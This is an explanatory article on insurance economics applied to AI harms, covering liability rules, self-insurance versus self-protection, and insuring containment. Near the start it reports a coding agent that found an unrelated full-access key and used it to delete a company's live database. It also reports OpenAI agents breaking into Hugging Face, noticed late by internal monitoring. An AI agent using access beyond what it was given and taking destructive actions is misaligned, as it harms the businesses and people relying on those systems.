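# Market insurance, self-insurance and self-protection against AI harms: substitutes or complements

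## Background: insurance, liability and three ways to reduce an AI loss

A company that faces a possible loss can respond in three ways. It can buy market insurance, a contract under which an insurer pays some or all of the loss in return for a premium. It can spend money to make the loss smaller if it happens, which economists call self-insurance. Or it can make the loss less likely, by spending money or by holding back from something risky, which they call self-protection. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew this distinction in 1972 and showed that market insurance tends to replace self-insurance but can encourage self-protection when the premium falls as the risk falls. Their work bears on whether AI companies that insure against the harm their systems do to other people will become more or less willing to hold back dangerous capabilities.

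An accident in April 2026 illustrates the three responses. PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A coding agent is an AI system that can run commands as well as write text. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. On April 24 the agent was working in a test version of the software when it hit a problem with its login credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Rental companies lost bookings, and some could not find records for customers who had come to pick up a car. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production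 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation of the deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers keys limited to one project or one environment. A narrower key would have been self-protection, since it could have made the deletion less likely. The explicit safety rules that Crane had written into the agent's configuration were also self-protection, and they evidently lowered the probability of an accident without bringing it to zero.

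Other measures affected the size of the loss. Railway's dashboard already held every deletion for 48 hours so that a customer could undo it, but the interface that programs use did not, and Railway extended the delay to it only after the accident. Railway also kept backups off-site, and Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered the database from the accident in full. These are self-insurance. (Some later retellings have a three-month-old copy as the newest to survive. Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science as well.)

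Of the three ways to reduce the loss, market insurance is the least certain to work here. Salangsang (2026) points out in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that cyber policies are written for intruders who lack authorized access. The agent used valid credentials, so there may have been no insured event.

### What a premium pays for

The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A company with a 2% chance each year of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. An insurer that covers many such companies, whose accidents are independent, will pay out about $20,000 per company per year. A premium equal to the expected loss is the fair price, but insurers must charge more to cover staff, capital and the cost of handling claims. This extra charge is the loading. With a loading of 25% of the expected loss, the premium is $25,000.

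Risk aversion is the usual explanation for why someone would pay $25,000 to be rid of an expected loss of $20,000. A risk-averse buyer prefers a certain loss to a gamble with the same expected loss, because a dollar matters more to it after an accident, when money is short, than before. While the buyer is only partly covered, one more dollar of cover is worth more than its fair price, so at that price the buyer keeps adding cover until an accident would make no difference to its wealth. This reasoning underlies a standard theorem in the lecture notes *Economics of insurance* that full insurance is optimal without a loading. With a loading, the last dollars of cover are worth less than their price, so the buyer chooses less than full cover.

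This describes households better than it describes large companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats firms as typically risk-neutral, meaning they care about the expected loss and not how much actual losses might vary around it. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, says large firms buy insurance anyway for the services that come with a policy, such as claims handling and advice on preventing losses.

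Self-protection and self-insurance can cut the expected loss by the same amount but leave a company exposed to losses of different sizes. Suppose the company in the example can either halve the probability of the loss to 1% (self-protection) or halve its size to $500,000 (self-insurance). Both bring the expected loss down to $10,000, but with self-protection the company can still lose $1 million in a bad year, rather than $500,000. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012), a study of American health insurance, shows more generally that for an equal cut in the expected loss, self-insurance narrows the spread of outcomes more. A risk-averse person therefore wants a bigger cut in the expected loss from the last dollar of self-protection than from the last dollar of self-insurance.

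One of the two problems in every insurance market is moral hazard, where an insured party has less incentive to take precautions because the insurer bears the loss. A company that would have paid $6,000 a year to halve its $20,000 expected loss has no financial reason to do so once a policy covers the whole loss at a fixed premium. This effect can be larger when a policy covers more, so Trout treats the policy limit (the most a policy will pay) as the main determinant of moral hazard.

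Adverse selection affects who buys insurance. If an insurer cannot tell safe buyers from risky ones and charges them all the same price, that price is too low for the risky buyers and too high for the safe ones, who drop out. Ehrlich and Yin stress that even a risk-averse person can then sensibly go without insurance, particularly if they have cheap ways to prevent or limit the loss.

### Harm to others

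In the example so far, the company that could prevent the loss would also suffer it. But much of the worry about AI concerns losses that fall on somebody else. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by breaking into its systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI worked out that it was responsible.

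A company that cares only about profit has no reason to spend money on preventing harm to strangers unless a legal rule makes it pay. The main such rule is liability, the duty to compensate people one has harmed, though taxes and regulation can partly serve the same purpose. Customers have some protection without such a rule because they can leave or bargain for better terms, so Trout expects markets to support precautions better when the victim is a buyer of the product than when the victim is a bystander.

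The law has two basic forms of liability. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care, the standard the court sets. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) compares the two with a simple model. An injurer spends *x* on care, and an accident happens with probability *p(x)* and does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The table applies the model, with invented figures, to a company whose AI agent could do $10 million of harm to strangers.

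| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total social cost | Company's cost with no liability | Company's cost under strict liability | Company's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $100,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| $300,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |

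The best choice for society is for the company to spend $100,000 on care. With no liability, the company spends nothing. Under strict liability, it bears the whole social cost, so it spends $100,000. Under negligence, with due care set at $100,000, it spends the same amount, because that is just enough to avoid paying for accidents. The remaining 2% chance of a $10 million loss falls on the company under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

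A court also needs less information under strict liability, where it has to know only the harm. Under negligence, it must also work out what the best level of care would have been and what care the company actually took. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court cannot observe this, so it cannot include it in due care, and a negligence rule gives drivers no reason to check. Much AI safety work is probably similar. A court could establish that a developer ran a safety test before release, but would struggle to establish how attentively the staff read the results.

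In practice, American courts mostly apply negligence. They reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that are highly dangerous even with reasonable care, such as using explosives. Shavell (2018) argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a serious mistake, because it exempts every common dangerous activity. This could matter a lot for AI, because a dangerous use might be subject to strict liability when it is new but not once many companies have adopted it, even if it is no safer.

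*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies four ways American law could impose liability for AI harms. Two are negligence and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The third is products liability, which makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products. The fourth is employers' liability for their employees' wrongs, which courts might extend to AI agents acting for a designer or a user. Who is liable depends on what went wrong. If a system was not good enough for its task, or pursued something other than what its user wanted, its developer or provider will tend to be liable. A deployer (a company that uses the model in its own business or product) may also be liable if it should have known the system's limits. Anyone who deliberately misused the system is liable, but may have no money to pay.

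Liability creates the demand for liability insurance, which pays what the insured owes to others it has harmed. First-party insurance covers the insured's own losses. A homeowner with fire insurance still does not want a fire, since no policy replaces everything a fire destroys. A company with liability insurance, however, may lose very little when a stranger is hurt, because its main reason to care was the legal bill, which the insurer now pays. The size of a liability payment also depends on a court or a settlement, often years later, rather than on a repair bill. The PocketOS accident could have led to both kinds of claim. The outage and the rebuilding were the company's own losses, while the lost bookings were losses to the rental companies.

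Companies buy liability insurance against negligence claims because courts and employees make mistakes. In the simple model of negligence, which leaves out such mistakes, every company takes due care, so no court finds anyone negligent and nobody needs the insurance. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) analyses strict liability and negligence when injurers and victims can insure. Insurance evens out the difference between the two rules in who bears the risk. It also changes the incentive to take care, and how it does so depends on what insurers know about the behaviour of the people they cover.

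### Sorting AI measures

Most of what AI companies do about possible harm fits one of the three classes.

| Measure | Class | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not building or not releasing a capability | Self-protection | Removes the occasion for harm |
| Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and keep within its instructions | Self-protection | Makes harmful actions rarer |
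| Checks on who may use a model | Self-protection | Keep out some of the people who would misuse it |
| Narrow credentials for agents | Self-protection | Put live systems out of reach |
| Fast shutdown | Self-insurance | Cuts short a harmful action already under way |
| Incident response | Self-insurance | Limits the spread of damage and speeds recovery |
| Backups and delayed deletion | Self-insurance | Make destroyed data recoverable |
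| Downstream defences, such as software patches for likely targets | Self-insurance | Reduce the damage that a misused model can do |
| Liability policy | Market insurance | Pays the victims' claims |
| First-party cyber policy | Market insurance | Pays the company's own losses |

Papers label these measures differently. *Prevention and precaution* (Courbage, Rey and Treich) uses "prevention" for both self-protection and self-insurance, while Courbage (2017) uses it only for measures that lower the probability of a loss.

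A bigger difficulty is that whether a measure is self-insurance or self-protection depends on what one counts as the loss. Railway's 48-hour delay does not change the probability that a live database is deleted, but it makes the deletion easy to reverse, so it is self-insurance if the loss is the deletion. If the loss is the permanent disappearance of customer records, the delay is self-protection, because it makes that loss less likely. Both descriptions are valid, but for questions about insurance it makes sense to start from the event that a policy names, because the insurer has to estimate that event's probability. The downstream defences in the table are self-insurance only if the event is the misuse of a model. A hospital that patches its software would say that it had made an attack on itself less likely to succeed, which is self-protection.

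Monitoring can be self-protection or self-insurance, depending on when it works. A monitor that blocks an agent's command before it runs is self-protection. One that raises an alarm halfway through a break-in can only limit the damage, which is self-insurance. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and Fortune reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19. OpenAI found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21. The alert came so late that it helped mainly to establish who had done it. OpenAI conceded that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response, which would have been self-insurance if the break-in had already begun and self-protection if it had not.

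Health economists have long had trouble separating self-insurance from self-protection. Ehrlich and Yin class monitoring one's health for early signs of serious illness as self-insurance and annual checkups as self-protection, but they accept that some measures do both. For monitoring an AI system, it is sensible to estimate separately how much it reduces the probability of a loss and how much it reduces the size of the loss. An insurer that wants to reward monitoring would need both estimates anyway.

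Staged release means giving a new model to a small group first and widening access later. A small, well-chosen group makes it less likely that a user will do something catastrophic, and a small group reduces the total harm from a fault that hurts every user a little. Staged release also gives the developer time to learn, which economists discuss under the term precaution. Courbage and colleagues define precaution as a prudent and temporary measure against a risk that is imperfectly known. A developer takes such a measure when it holds a model back for a month while outsiders test it, and it may well lift the restriction if the tests go well.

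A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. It issues policies and collects premiums, so it looks like market insurance. But unless the captive buys cover from an outside insurer (reinsurance), any claim it pays comes out of the same group's money. The group still bears the risk, and the loss is no smaller or less likely. This is called retention, because the firm keeps the risk. Businesses often call it "self-insurance", which is easily confused with Ehrlich and Becker's use of the term. Economists also use the term loosely. Ehrlich and Yin list medical savings accounts as an example of self-insurance, on the broader view that it includes any way of moving income from good times to bad. A savings account or a captive can help to pay for a loss, but it doesn't make the victim's injury any less severe, which is what matters when the harm falls on others.

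Potential victims can also protect themselves. A bank that keeps good backups limits the damage an attacker with an AI model can do to it. This is self-insurance for the bank, but it also reduces the AI developer's future liability, and the bank pays for it. Whether victims take such care depends on the liability rule. In Shavell's model, victims who can count on full compensation under strict liability take no care. Courts can restore their incentive with a defence of contributory negligence, which bars a victim from recovering damages if its own care fell short. Under a negligence rule without this defence, victims still take care, because they expect injurers to take due care and therefore owe them nothing.

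### Care, activity and withheld capabilities

The level of care is how carefully someone does something, and the level of activity is how much of it they do. A driver chooses how fast to drive and how many miles to drive, and both affect how many pedestrians get hurt. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that strict liability and negligence control care equally well but differ in how well they control activity. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they make a trip only if it is worth more to them than its full cost, including the expected harm to pedestrians. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing for accidents and so takes some trips that are not worth that cost.

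For example, suppose the figures for the AI agent apply to each deployment. With the best level of care, a deployment costs $100,000 in precautions and leaves $200,000 of expected harm. If it would earn the company $200,000 before these costs, society loses $100,000 on it. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm too, so it turns the deployment down. Under negligence, it owes nothing for the remaining harm once it has taken due care, so it goes ahead and makes a $100,000 profit. Shavell notes that this excess activity matters more when more expected harm remains after due care. The most dangerous AI capabilities are presumably those that leave the most expected harm even when handled carefully.

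The argument assumes that the company collects the whole benefit of its activity, which is often untrue. If an AI model that helps design drugs is worth far more to patients than its developer can charge, strict liability could lead the developer to withhold it even though society would be better off with it. Negligence can lead to the opposite error, in which a developer releases a model that does more harm than good. Which error is worse depends on the capability.

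Capability restriction means not building, not releasing or limiting access to an AI capability that could cause serious harm. It can change a developer's level of care or its level of activity. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons before releasing it takes more care, while one that never releases the model reduces its activity. Courbage classifies the second kind of decision separately, as avoiding a risk altogether, and gives the example of a firm that abandons a new product for fear of lawsuits. In Ehrlich and Becker's terms, it is the limiting case of self-protection, in which the probability of that particular loss is zero. Many real restrictions change both levels. For example, offering a model only to vetted security researchers is a more careful way to release it and also makes the release much smaller.

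Whether restricting a capability legally counts as care or activity depends on whether a court would examine the decision to release it. If judges are willing to ask whether a reasonable developer would have released the capability at all, releasing it can be negligent, and restricting it counts as care. If they take the release as given and ask only about the safeguards, restriction is a matter of activity, and a negligence rule does nothing to encourage it. A developer could then face heavy pressure to add safeguards to a dangerous capability but none to leave it out. Courts usually avoid judging activity levels because they would have to decide how much of something a person ought to do.

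An insurer can charge more for a model with a certain capability even if a court would not consider the release careless, although it has reason to do so only if the capability adds to the claims it expects to pay. It may also find capabilities easier to price than care. Trout observes that insurers usually find it harder to assess how careful a policyholder is than how much of an activity it carries out. Outsiders can see fairly easily whether a company has released a capability, but it is harder for them to see how well the company guards that capability day to day.

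## Why insurance replaces spending that makes a loss smaller

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, modelled one buyer with wealth *W*, who suffers a single loss with probability *p* and otherwise suffers none. Spending *c* on self-insurance brings the loss down to *L(c)*, and each further dollar saves less than the one before. The buyer can also buy cover at a premium of *q* per dollar, so that cover of *I* dollars costs *qI*. The buyer ends up with one of two amounts:

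- *W − c − qI* if there is no loss
- *W − c − qI − L(c) + I* if there is one

Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2016), in *Behavioral foundations of the substitutability between insurance and self-insurance*, find the best choice by comparing what the last dollar does in each use. A dollar of premium and a dollar of self-insurance cost the same, since either one leaves the buyer a dollar poorer whether or not the loss happens. Either one pays off only after a loss. The dollar of premium then brings in *1/q* dollars of cover, and the dollar of self-insurance makes the loss smaller by *−L′(c)*, the slope of the loss function with its sign reversed. A buyer who uses both will shift money between them until the two returns are equal:

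*−L′(c) = 1/q*

Market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes in the sense that a lower price for insurance leads the buyer to spend less on self-insurance. When cover costs 10 cents per dollar, a dollar of premium pays $10 if the loss occurs, so self-insurance is worth buying as long as the next dollar spent on it reduces the loss by at least $10. If the price falls to 5 cents, a dollar of premium pays $20, and the buyer drops every measure that saves between $10 and $20 per dollar.

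The buyer's attitude to risk does not appear in the condition. Among people who buy some cover, those who are more risk-averse buy more of it but spend the same on self-insurance. If cover is too expensive to be worth buying, self-insurance is the only protection left, and more risk-averse people spend more on it.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an AI accident has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and would cost a company *L(c) = 1000 − 100√c*, where *c* is its spending on containment and both amounts are in millions of dollars. The next million spent on containment reduces the loss by about *50/√c* million, so the condition gives *c = 2500q²*, where *q* is the premium per dollar of cover. At the fair premium of 5 cents, the company spends $6.25 million on containment and the loss is $750 million. At 10 cents, it spends $25 million and the loss is $500 million.

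How much cover the company buys, and what it would do without insurance, depend on how risk-averse it is. In the table, the company has $1.2 billion and values a dollar four times as much when its wealth is halved. The last column is for a risk-neutral company.

| Insurance on offer | Spending on self-insurance | Loss if it happens | Cover bought | Spending by a risk-neutral company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
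| None | $33 million | $425 million | None | $6.25 million |
| 10 cents per dollar of cover | $25 million | $500 million | $138 million | $6.25 million |
| 5 cents per dollar of cover | $6.25 million | $750 million | $750 million | $6.25 million |
| Any loss paid in full for a fixed premium | $0 | $1,000 million | Whole loss | $0 |

Insurance replaces some self-insurance, as the first three rows show. Without insurance, the risk-averse company spends $33 million on containment to guard against a ruinous year. With fairly priced cover, it spends $6.25 million, the amount that minimizes containment costs plus expected losses. A risk-neutral company spends $6.25 million with or without this cover. If Trout is right that large firms are typically risk-neutral, this effect should be small for the biggest AI developers.

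The other claim is that insurance completely removes the incentive to limit a loss. The last row shows this moral hazard, with the company spending nothing on containment whatever its attitude to risk. The insurer has to charge at least $50 million a year to break even. Sensible containment would have cost $6.25 million a year and left an expected loss of $37.5 million, a total of $43.75 million, so the arrangement wastes $6.25 million a year. Ehrlich and Becker did not solve this problem. Loubergé and Dionne (2024), in *Developments in Risk and Insurance Economics*, point out that the 1972 paper did not cover asymmetric information, where the insured knows something that the insurer does not.

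A policy's effect depends on who keeps the money saved when the insured makes a loss smaller. In Ehrlich and Becker's model, the policy pays a set sum, so the insured keeps the saving. *The self-insurance clauses puzzle* (Couture, Brunette and colleagues, 2016) models two versions. In one, the insurer sees the spending and sells cover for the reduced loss, so the buyer saves on the premium. In the other, the insurer cannot see the spending and pays a sum based on what the loss would have been without it. Both versions lead to *−L′(c) = 1/q*, so if the probability of the loss is known, the buyer chooses the same self-insurance whether or not the insurer can see the spending.

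This makes it puzzling that insurers often require self-insurance in their contracts. Couture and colleagues mention compulsory helmets for building workers and management plans for insured forests. According to *On the uselessness of self-insurance clauses?*, such terms are useless at best, and at worst they put people off buying insurance. But the puzzle depends on the policy paying a set sum. Most liability policies pay the actual claim, up to a limit, for a premium fixed at the start of the year. Such policies are much closer to the last row of the table, where an insurer has an obvious reason to require helmets.

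### The Montreal experiment

Pannequin and colleagues also ran the first laboratory test of the substitution result. They recruited 117 students and workers in Montreal, with an average age of 30, and first measured each person's risk aversion with ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. In each of the six rounds that followed, participants received 1,000 units of experimental money and faced a 10% chance of losing all of it. They could choose among 21 levels of insurance and 21 levels of self-insurance, in almost any combination, and try out as many combinations as they liked before deciding. One round, drawn at random, counted towards their pay.

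The self-insurance schedule never changed. The first 5 units spent saved 90 units of wealth after an accident, 60 units saved 630, and nothing could save more than 730. Only the insurance tariff varied. The price per unit of cover was 0.05 (half the fair price), 0.10 (fair) or 0.15, and there was either no fixed fee or a fee of 50 units. These are the averages over both fees:

| Price per unit of cover | Insurance | Wealth saved by self-insurance | Total protection |
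|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 389 | 219 | 609 |
| 0.10 | 323 | 277 | 600 |
| 0.15 | 287 | 296 | 584 |

People replaced some insurance with self-insurance when the price of insurance tripled. They bought 26% less insurance and protected 35% more of their wealth through self-insurance. Some switched from one to the other, and others adjusted the amounts. The fixed fee led a few people to drop insurance but didn't significantly change self-insurance. This fits the condition, because a fee doesn't change how much coverage the next dollar of premium buys.

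The amounts were far from those predicted, though. At the lowest insurance price, nobody should have used self-insurance, because the first unit spent on it saved 18 while a unit spent on premium brought in 20, but the median participant saved 90 units with it. At the fair price, people who used both tools should have saved at least 365 units through self-insurance, but their median was 272.5. At the highest price, they should have saved 570, but their median was about 445. Total protection hardly changed, which led Pannequin and colleagues to suggest that people have an overall level of protection in mind and trade off the two tools within it.

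The policy implications are less settled. The 2016 paper warned that subsidised insurance would crowd out self-insurance and was doomed to fail. The journal version, *Are insurance and self-insurance substitutes?* (Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette, 2020), concludes that a subsidy reduces self-insurance far less than the theory predicts, and that expensive insurance encourages self-insurance less than predicted. The later conclusion fits the results better. However, the participants were individuals protecting play money, part of which they would take home, and the losses were their own. A large company with a risk department might respond more sharply to prices, and the experiment did not include a policy that pays whatever the loss turns out to be.

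### Where the result can fail

The basic model assumes that self-insurance always works. But a shutdown procedure or a backup can fail when it is needed, leaving the company with both the full loss and the bill for the measure. Couture and colleagues report that Briys and colleagues showed in 1991 that insurance and self-insurance may be complements in this case. Spending on an unreliable measure makes the worst outcome slightly worse, and a company already close to ruin in that outcome may not want to take the chance. Insurance gives the company more money in that outcome, so cheaper cover can make it more willing to pay for a measure that might not work.

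Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, also considered unreliable self-insurance, as part of a check on whether Ehrlich and Becker's results depend on their use of expected utility theory. In that theory, people dislike risk because an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are. In the dual theory, which Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987, people dislike risk because they give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify. Couture and colleagues report that Courbage proved the basic substitution result under the dual theory too, so the result does not seem to depend on one way of modelling risk aversion.

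More recently, Bourgeon and Picard (2026), in *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability*, replaced the assumption of a single possible loss with losses of many sizes. They find that self-insurance and market insurance can be complements if self-insurance does little to reduce large losses and the loading is high. The reason is probably similar to the one for unreliable measures, because money spent on small incidents is no longer available when a large one occurs. Both conditions are plausible for AI. Accidents range from a deleted file to a catastrophe, and a response team that deals well with the first may be useless in the second. Insurers also have few past claims from which to set a price, which could make the loading high. But the argument assumes that the company fears a large loss, so it has little force for one that is risk-neutral or expects to go bankrupt before paying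 in full.

It is also unclear whether insurance still replaces this spending when nobody knows the probability of a loss. Couture and colleagues found in 2016 that it might not if the insurer cannot see the buyer's spending and the buyer dislikes unknown odds. *Substitution between insurance and self-insurance*, a later analysis, finds that it does. But in that analysis only the policyholder is unsure of the odds, and with AI the insurer is unsure too.

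People who like risk are a further exception. *Are Compulsory Insurance and Self-Insurance Substitutes or Complements?* (2019) shows that risk lovers, who would otherwise buy neither, start to spend on self-insurance once the law makes them insure. An extra dollar is worth more to them when they are richer. Compulsory cover leaves them richer after a loss, so reducing that loss by a dollar becomes more worthwhile. Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2025), in *What if compulsory insurance triggered self-insurance?*, confirmed this in the laboratory and found the usual substitution among risk-averse people.

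### Containment by insured developers

If an AI developer is liable for the harm its model does, containment measures such as fast shutdown and incident response reduce what it will owe, and a liability policy passes part of that saving to the insurer. How much passes depends on the terms of the policy. Take the risk-neutral company from the example, assume it has the money to pay its debts, and give it a policy at a fixed premium:

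| Terms | Spending on containment | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer pays the first $300 million | $6.25 million | $750 million |
| Insurer pays the first $900 million | $1 million | $900 million |
| Insurer pays 80% of any loss | $0.25 million | $950 million |
| Company pays the first $50 million, insurer the rest | $0 | $1,000 million |

With a limit of $300 million, the company still pays for every dollar of loss above the limit, so it contains the accident as well as it would without insurance. With a limit of $900 million, it spends only enough to bring the loss down to the limit. This supports Trout's view that the limit matters most for moral hazard. The last row shows the effect of a deductible, the first part of a loss that the insured pays itself. Deductibles are a standard remedy for moral hazard, and this one gives the company a reason to avoid an accident. But once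 a large accident is under way, it gives the company no further reason to contain the damage, because the company will owe $50 million whether the damage is $200 million or $1 billion. Making the company pay a share of the whole loss, or everything above a limit, works better for containment.

Some containment costs arise only after an accident has begun. A developer that discovers people are using its model to attack hospitals could withdraw the model for a week. It would lose that week's revenue, while most of the benefit would go to the hospitals and, if the developer is liable, to its insurer. An uninsured developer that would have to pay for all the damage would withdraw the model whenever that prevented more harm than it cost. A fully insured developer would need some other reason to withdraw it, such as protecting its reputation or limiting next year's premium. An insurer could make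 withdrawal more likely by agreeing in advance to pay for lost revenue when a shutdown limits a claim.

A developer may also spend less on containment because it has become better at prevention. Ehrlich and Yin show that for a given amount of market insurance, self-insurance and self-protection are substitutes. In the example, if safety training halved the chance of an accident to 2.5%, a risk-neutral company without insurance would cut its containment spending from $6.25 million to about $1.6 million, and the loss from an accident would rise to $875 million. The cut is sensible if the $875 million is the whole harm, but not if courts would award much less than the harm done, because then the company was already spending too little on containment.

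### Defences by people who expect compensation

Liability gives potential victims something like a free insurance policy. As in Shavell's model, a bank that is certain to recover all its losses from an AI developer has no financial reason to keep good backups. Partial compensation has a weaker effect. A risk-neutral bank with the same loss function and 5% chance of an accident as the company in the example spends $6.25 million on its defences if it expects no compensation, $4 million if it expects to recover a fifth of its loss, and $1 million if it expects to recover three fifths.

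A developer's liability insurance can strengthen this effect even though the bank is not a party to the contract. Without insurance, the bank has to plan for the developer being unable to pay. A large policy makes payment more likely, so the bank gains less from its own precautions.

The closest parallel in the economics of self-insurance comes from American health care. Federal law requires most hospitals to give emergency treatment to anyone who needs it, even if they can't pay. Ehrlich and Yin treat this as self-insurance at zero cost to the patient, and argue that it gives people a reason to rely on free care instead of buying insurance. State relief after a disaster can work similarly. The parallel with AI is loose, because emergency care does not undo an illness, so people still have good reason to stay healthy, whereas a bank that gets its money back may be almost as well off as before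 and so have less reason to prevent the loss.

Many victims of AI harms, though, have little reason to expect full compensation. A hospital hit by an attacker who used an AI model may never learn which model. If it does, it still has to show that the developer is liable, and it may wait years for payment while its patients need treatment now. Most hospitals would probably keep patching their software however much insurance developers bought. Developers' insurance is more likely to replace victims' spending on making losses smaller when the developer is easy to identify and the loss is purely financial, as when a company's own AI agent deletes the company's records and the contract promises compensation.

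## When insurance encourages spending that makes a loss less likely

A company that spends *r* on self-protection is *r* poorer whether or not an accident happens, and gets only a lower probability of loss, *p(r)*, in return. Each further dollar lowers that probability by less than the one before. How much the company spends depends on whether it has insurance and whether its premium varies with *r*.

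Without insurance, a company with wealth *W* that faces a loss *L* keeps spending until

*−p′(r)[u(W − r) − u(W − r − L)] = (1 − p)u′(W − r) + p u′(W − r − L)*

Here *u* is the company's utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for it, and *u′* is the utility of one more dollar. The left side is the gain from the last dollar spent on prevention, which is the fall in the probability of an accident multiplied by the utility an accident would take away. The right side is the utility the company gives up by spending that dollar, averaged over the outcomes with and without an accident.

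With full cover at a fair premium that follows *r*, the company pays a premium of *p(r)L* and ends up with *W − r − p(r)L* whatever happens. It does best by making *r + p(r)L* as small as possible, so it spends until

*−p′(r)L = 1*

At that point, the last dollar spent on self-protection cuts the expected loss by a dollar. That level of spending is also best for society if *L* is the whole harm.

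With full cover at a premium that ignores *r*, self-protection saves the company nothing, so it spends nothing.

### What Ehrlich and Becker claimed

Ehrlich and Becker claimed only that market insurance and self-protection can be complements. In a passage reproduced on the blog Healthcare Economist, they describe two opposite effects. Insurance discourages self-protection because an insured person loses less in an accident and so gains less by avoiding one. It encourages self-protection if spending on prevention lowers the price of cover. When the insurer cannot observe that spending, only the first effect remains, and Ehrlich and Becker expected insurance to reduce self-protection in most such cases.

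The comparison is between a buyer who can get insurance and the same buyer when none is available. Courbage and colleagues note that whether insurance encourages spending to make a loss less likely depends on how likely the loss is. Cretarola (2025), in *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach*, states the relationship in terms of price, with more expensive insurance leading to less effort to lower the probability of a loss.

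### How the probability changes the answer

Suppose a company has $100 million and faces a possible loss of $90 million. Its utility is logarithmic, so a dollar is worth ten times as much to it when it has $10 million as when it has $100 million. The table shows how much the company would pay, at the margin, to lower the probability of the loss by one percentage point.

| Probability of the loss | No insurance | Full cover, fair premium that follows the risk | Full cover, premium that ignores spending |
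|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.11 million | $0.90 million | $0 |
| 10% | $1.21 million | $0.90 million | $0 |
| 17% | $0.91 million | $0.90 million | $0 |
| 30% | $0.62 million | $0.90 million | $0 |
| 50% | $0.42 million | $0.90 million | $0 |

The insured company's figure is always one percent of $90 million, because that is what it saves on its premium. The uninsured company's figure falls as the loss becomes more likely. A one-point cut brings it the same gain in utility at every probability, but the money it spends on the cut is worth more to it as the probability rises. At a probability of 1%, the company almost always pays out of $100 million, but at 50%, half the time it pays out of the $10 million that the loss leaves it. The two figures are equal at a probability of about 17%, so in this example insurance raises self-protection only for losses more likely than that.

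The 17% crossing point depends on the size of the loss. With the same wealth and utility, it is 48% for a loss of $10 million, 39% for $50 million and about 4% for $99 million. It falls as the loss approaches the company's total wealth, because the company then minds more, if an accident happens, about the money it has already spent.

A loading also moves the crossing point, which drops to about 12% if the insurer adds 25% to the fair premium and the company chooses how much cover to buy. A one-point cut in the probability of a loss is then worth about $1.10 million at a probability of 1% and $1.06 million at 50%. Both are more than the $0.90 million at a fair premium, because the company also saves some of the loading. So Cretarola's version of the claim does not hold for every price increase. At a probability of 50%, a moderate loading encourages self-protection, and the value falls to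 $0.42 million only when the loading is so high that the company buys no insurance.

The dependence on probability also arises outside expected utility. Li, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Self-protection and insurance demand with convex premium principles*, model buyers who judge a risk by, for example, the average of their worst outcomes. They find that insurance and self-protection are complements when the insurer sees the buyer's effort and substitutes when it does not. But in the simplest case, a company looks only at its worst 5% of outcomes and faces the same $90 million loss. Without insurance, if the loss has a probability below 5%, cutting that probability by one percentage point lowers the average of those outcomes by $18 million. If the probability is well above 5%, the same cut changes nothing, because all of the worst 5% are still losses. With full cover at a fair premium, the cut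 saves $0.90 million in both cases. So here too insurance weakens the incentive to prevent rare losses and strengthens the incentive to prevent common ones, even though the insurer sees the company's effort.

### Why risk aversion does not guarantee prevention

A risk-averse company with full cover at a fair, risk-based premium spends as much on self-protection as a risk-neutral company with no insurance. Both spend until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar (*−p′(r)L = 1*). Such insurance therefore raises self-protection only if a risk-averse company would spend less than a risk-neutral one when neither is insured. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that greater risk aversion raises self-insurance but does not always raise self-protection. The 1985 journal version covers the special case of quadratic utility,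 in which the value of an extra dollar falls in a straight line as wealth rises. In that case, greater risk aversion raises self-protection if the initial probability of loss is below one half, and lowers it if the probability is above one half.

Peter's (2024) review of the field, *The economics of self-protection*, explains the puzzle with an example. Someone has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. Spending 30 reduces that chance to 35%. This changes neither the average outcome, which is 135, nor the variance, the usual measure of spread. But the worst outcome falls from 100 to 70, because the person may pay for prevention and suffer the loss anyway. Insurance never lowers the worst outcome, since it takes money from the good outcome and adds it to the bad one.

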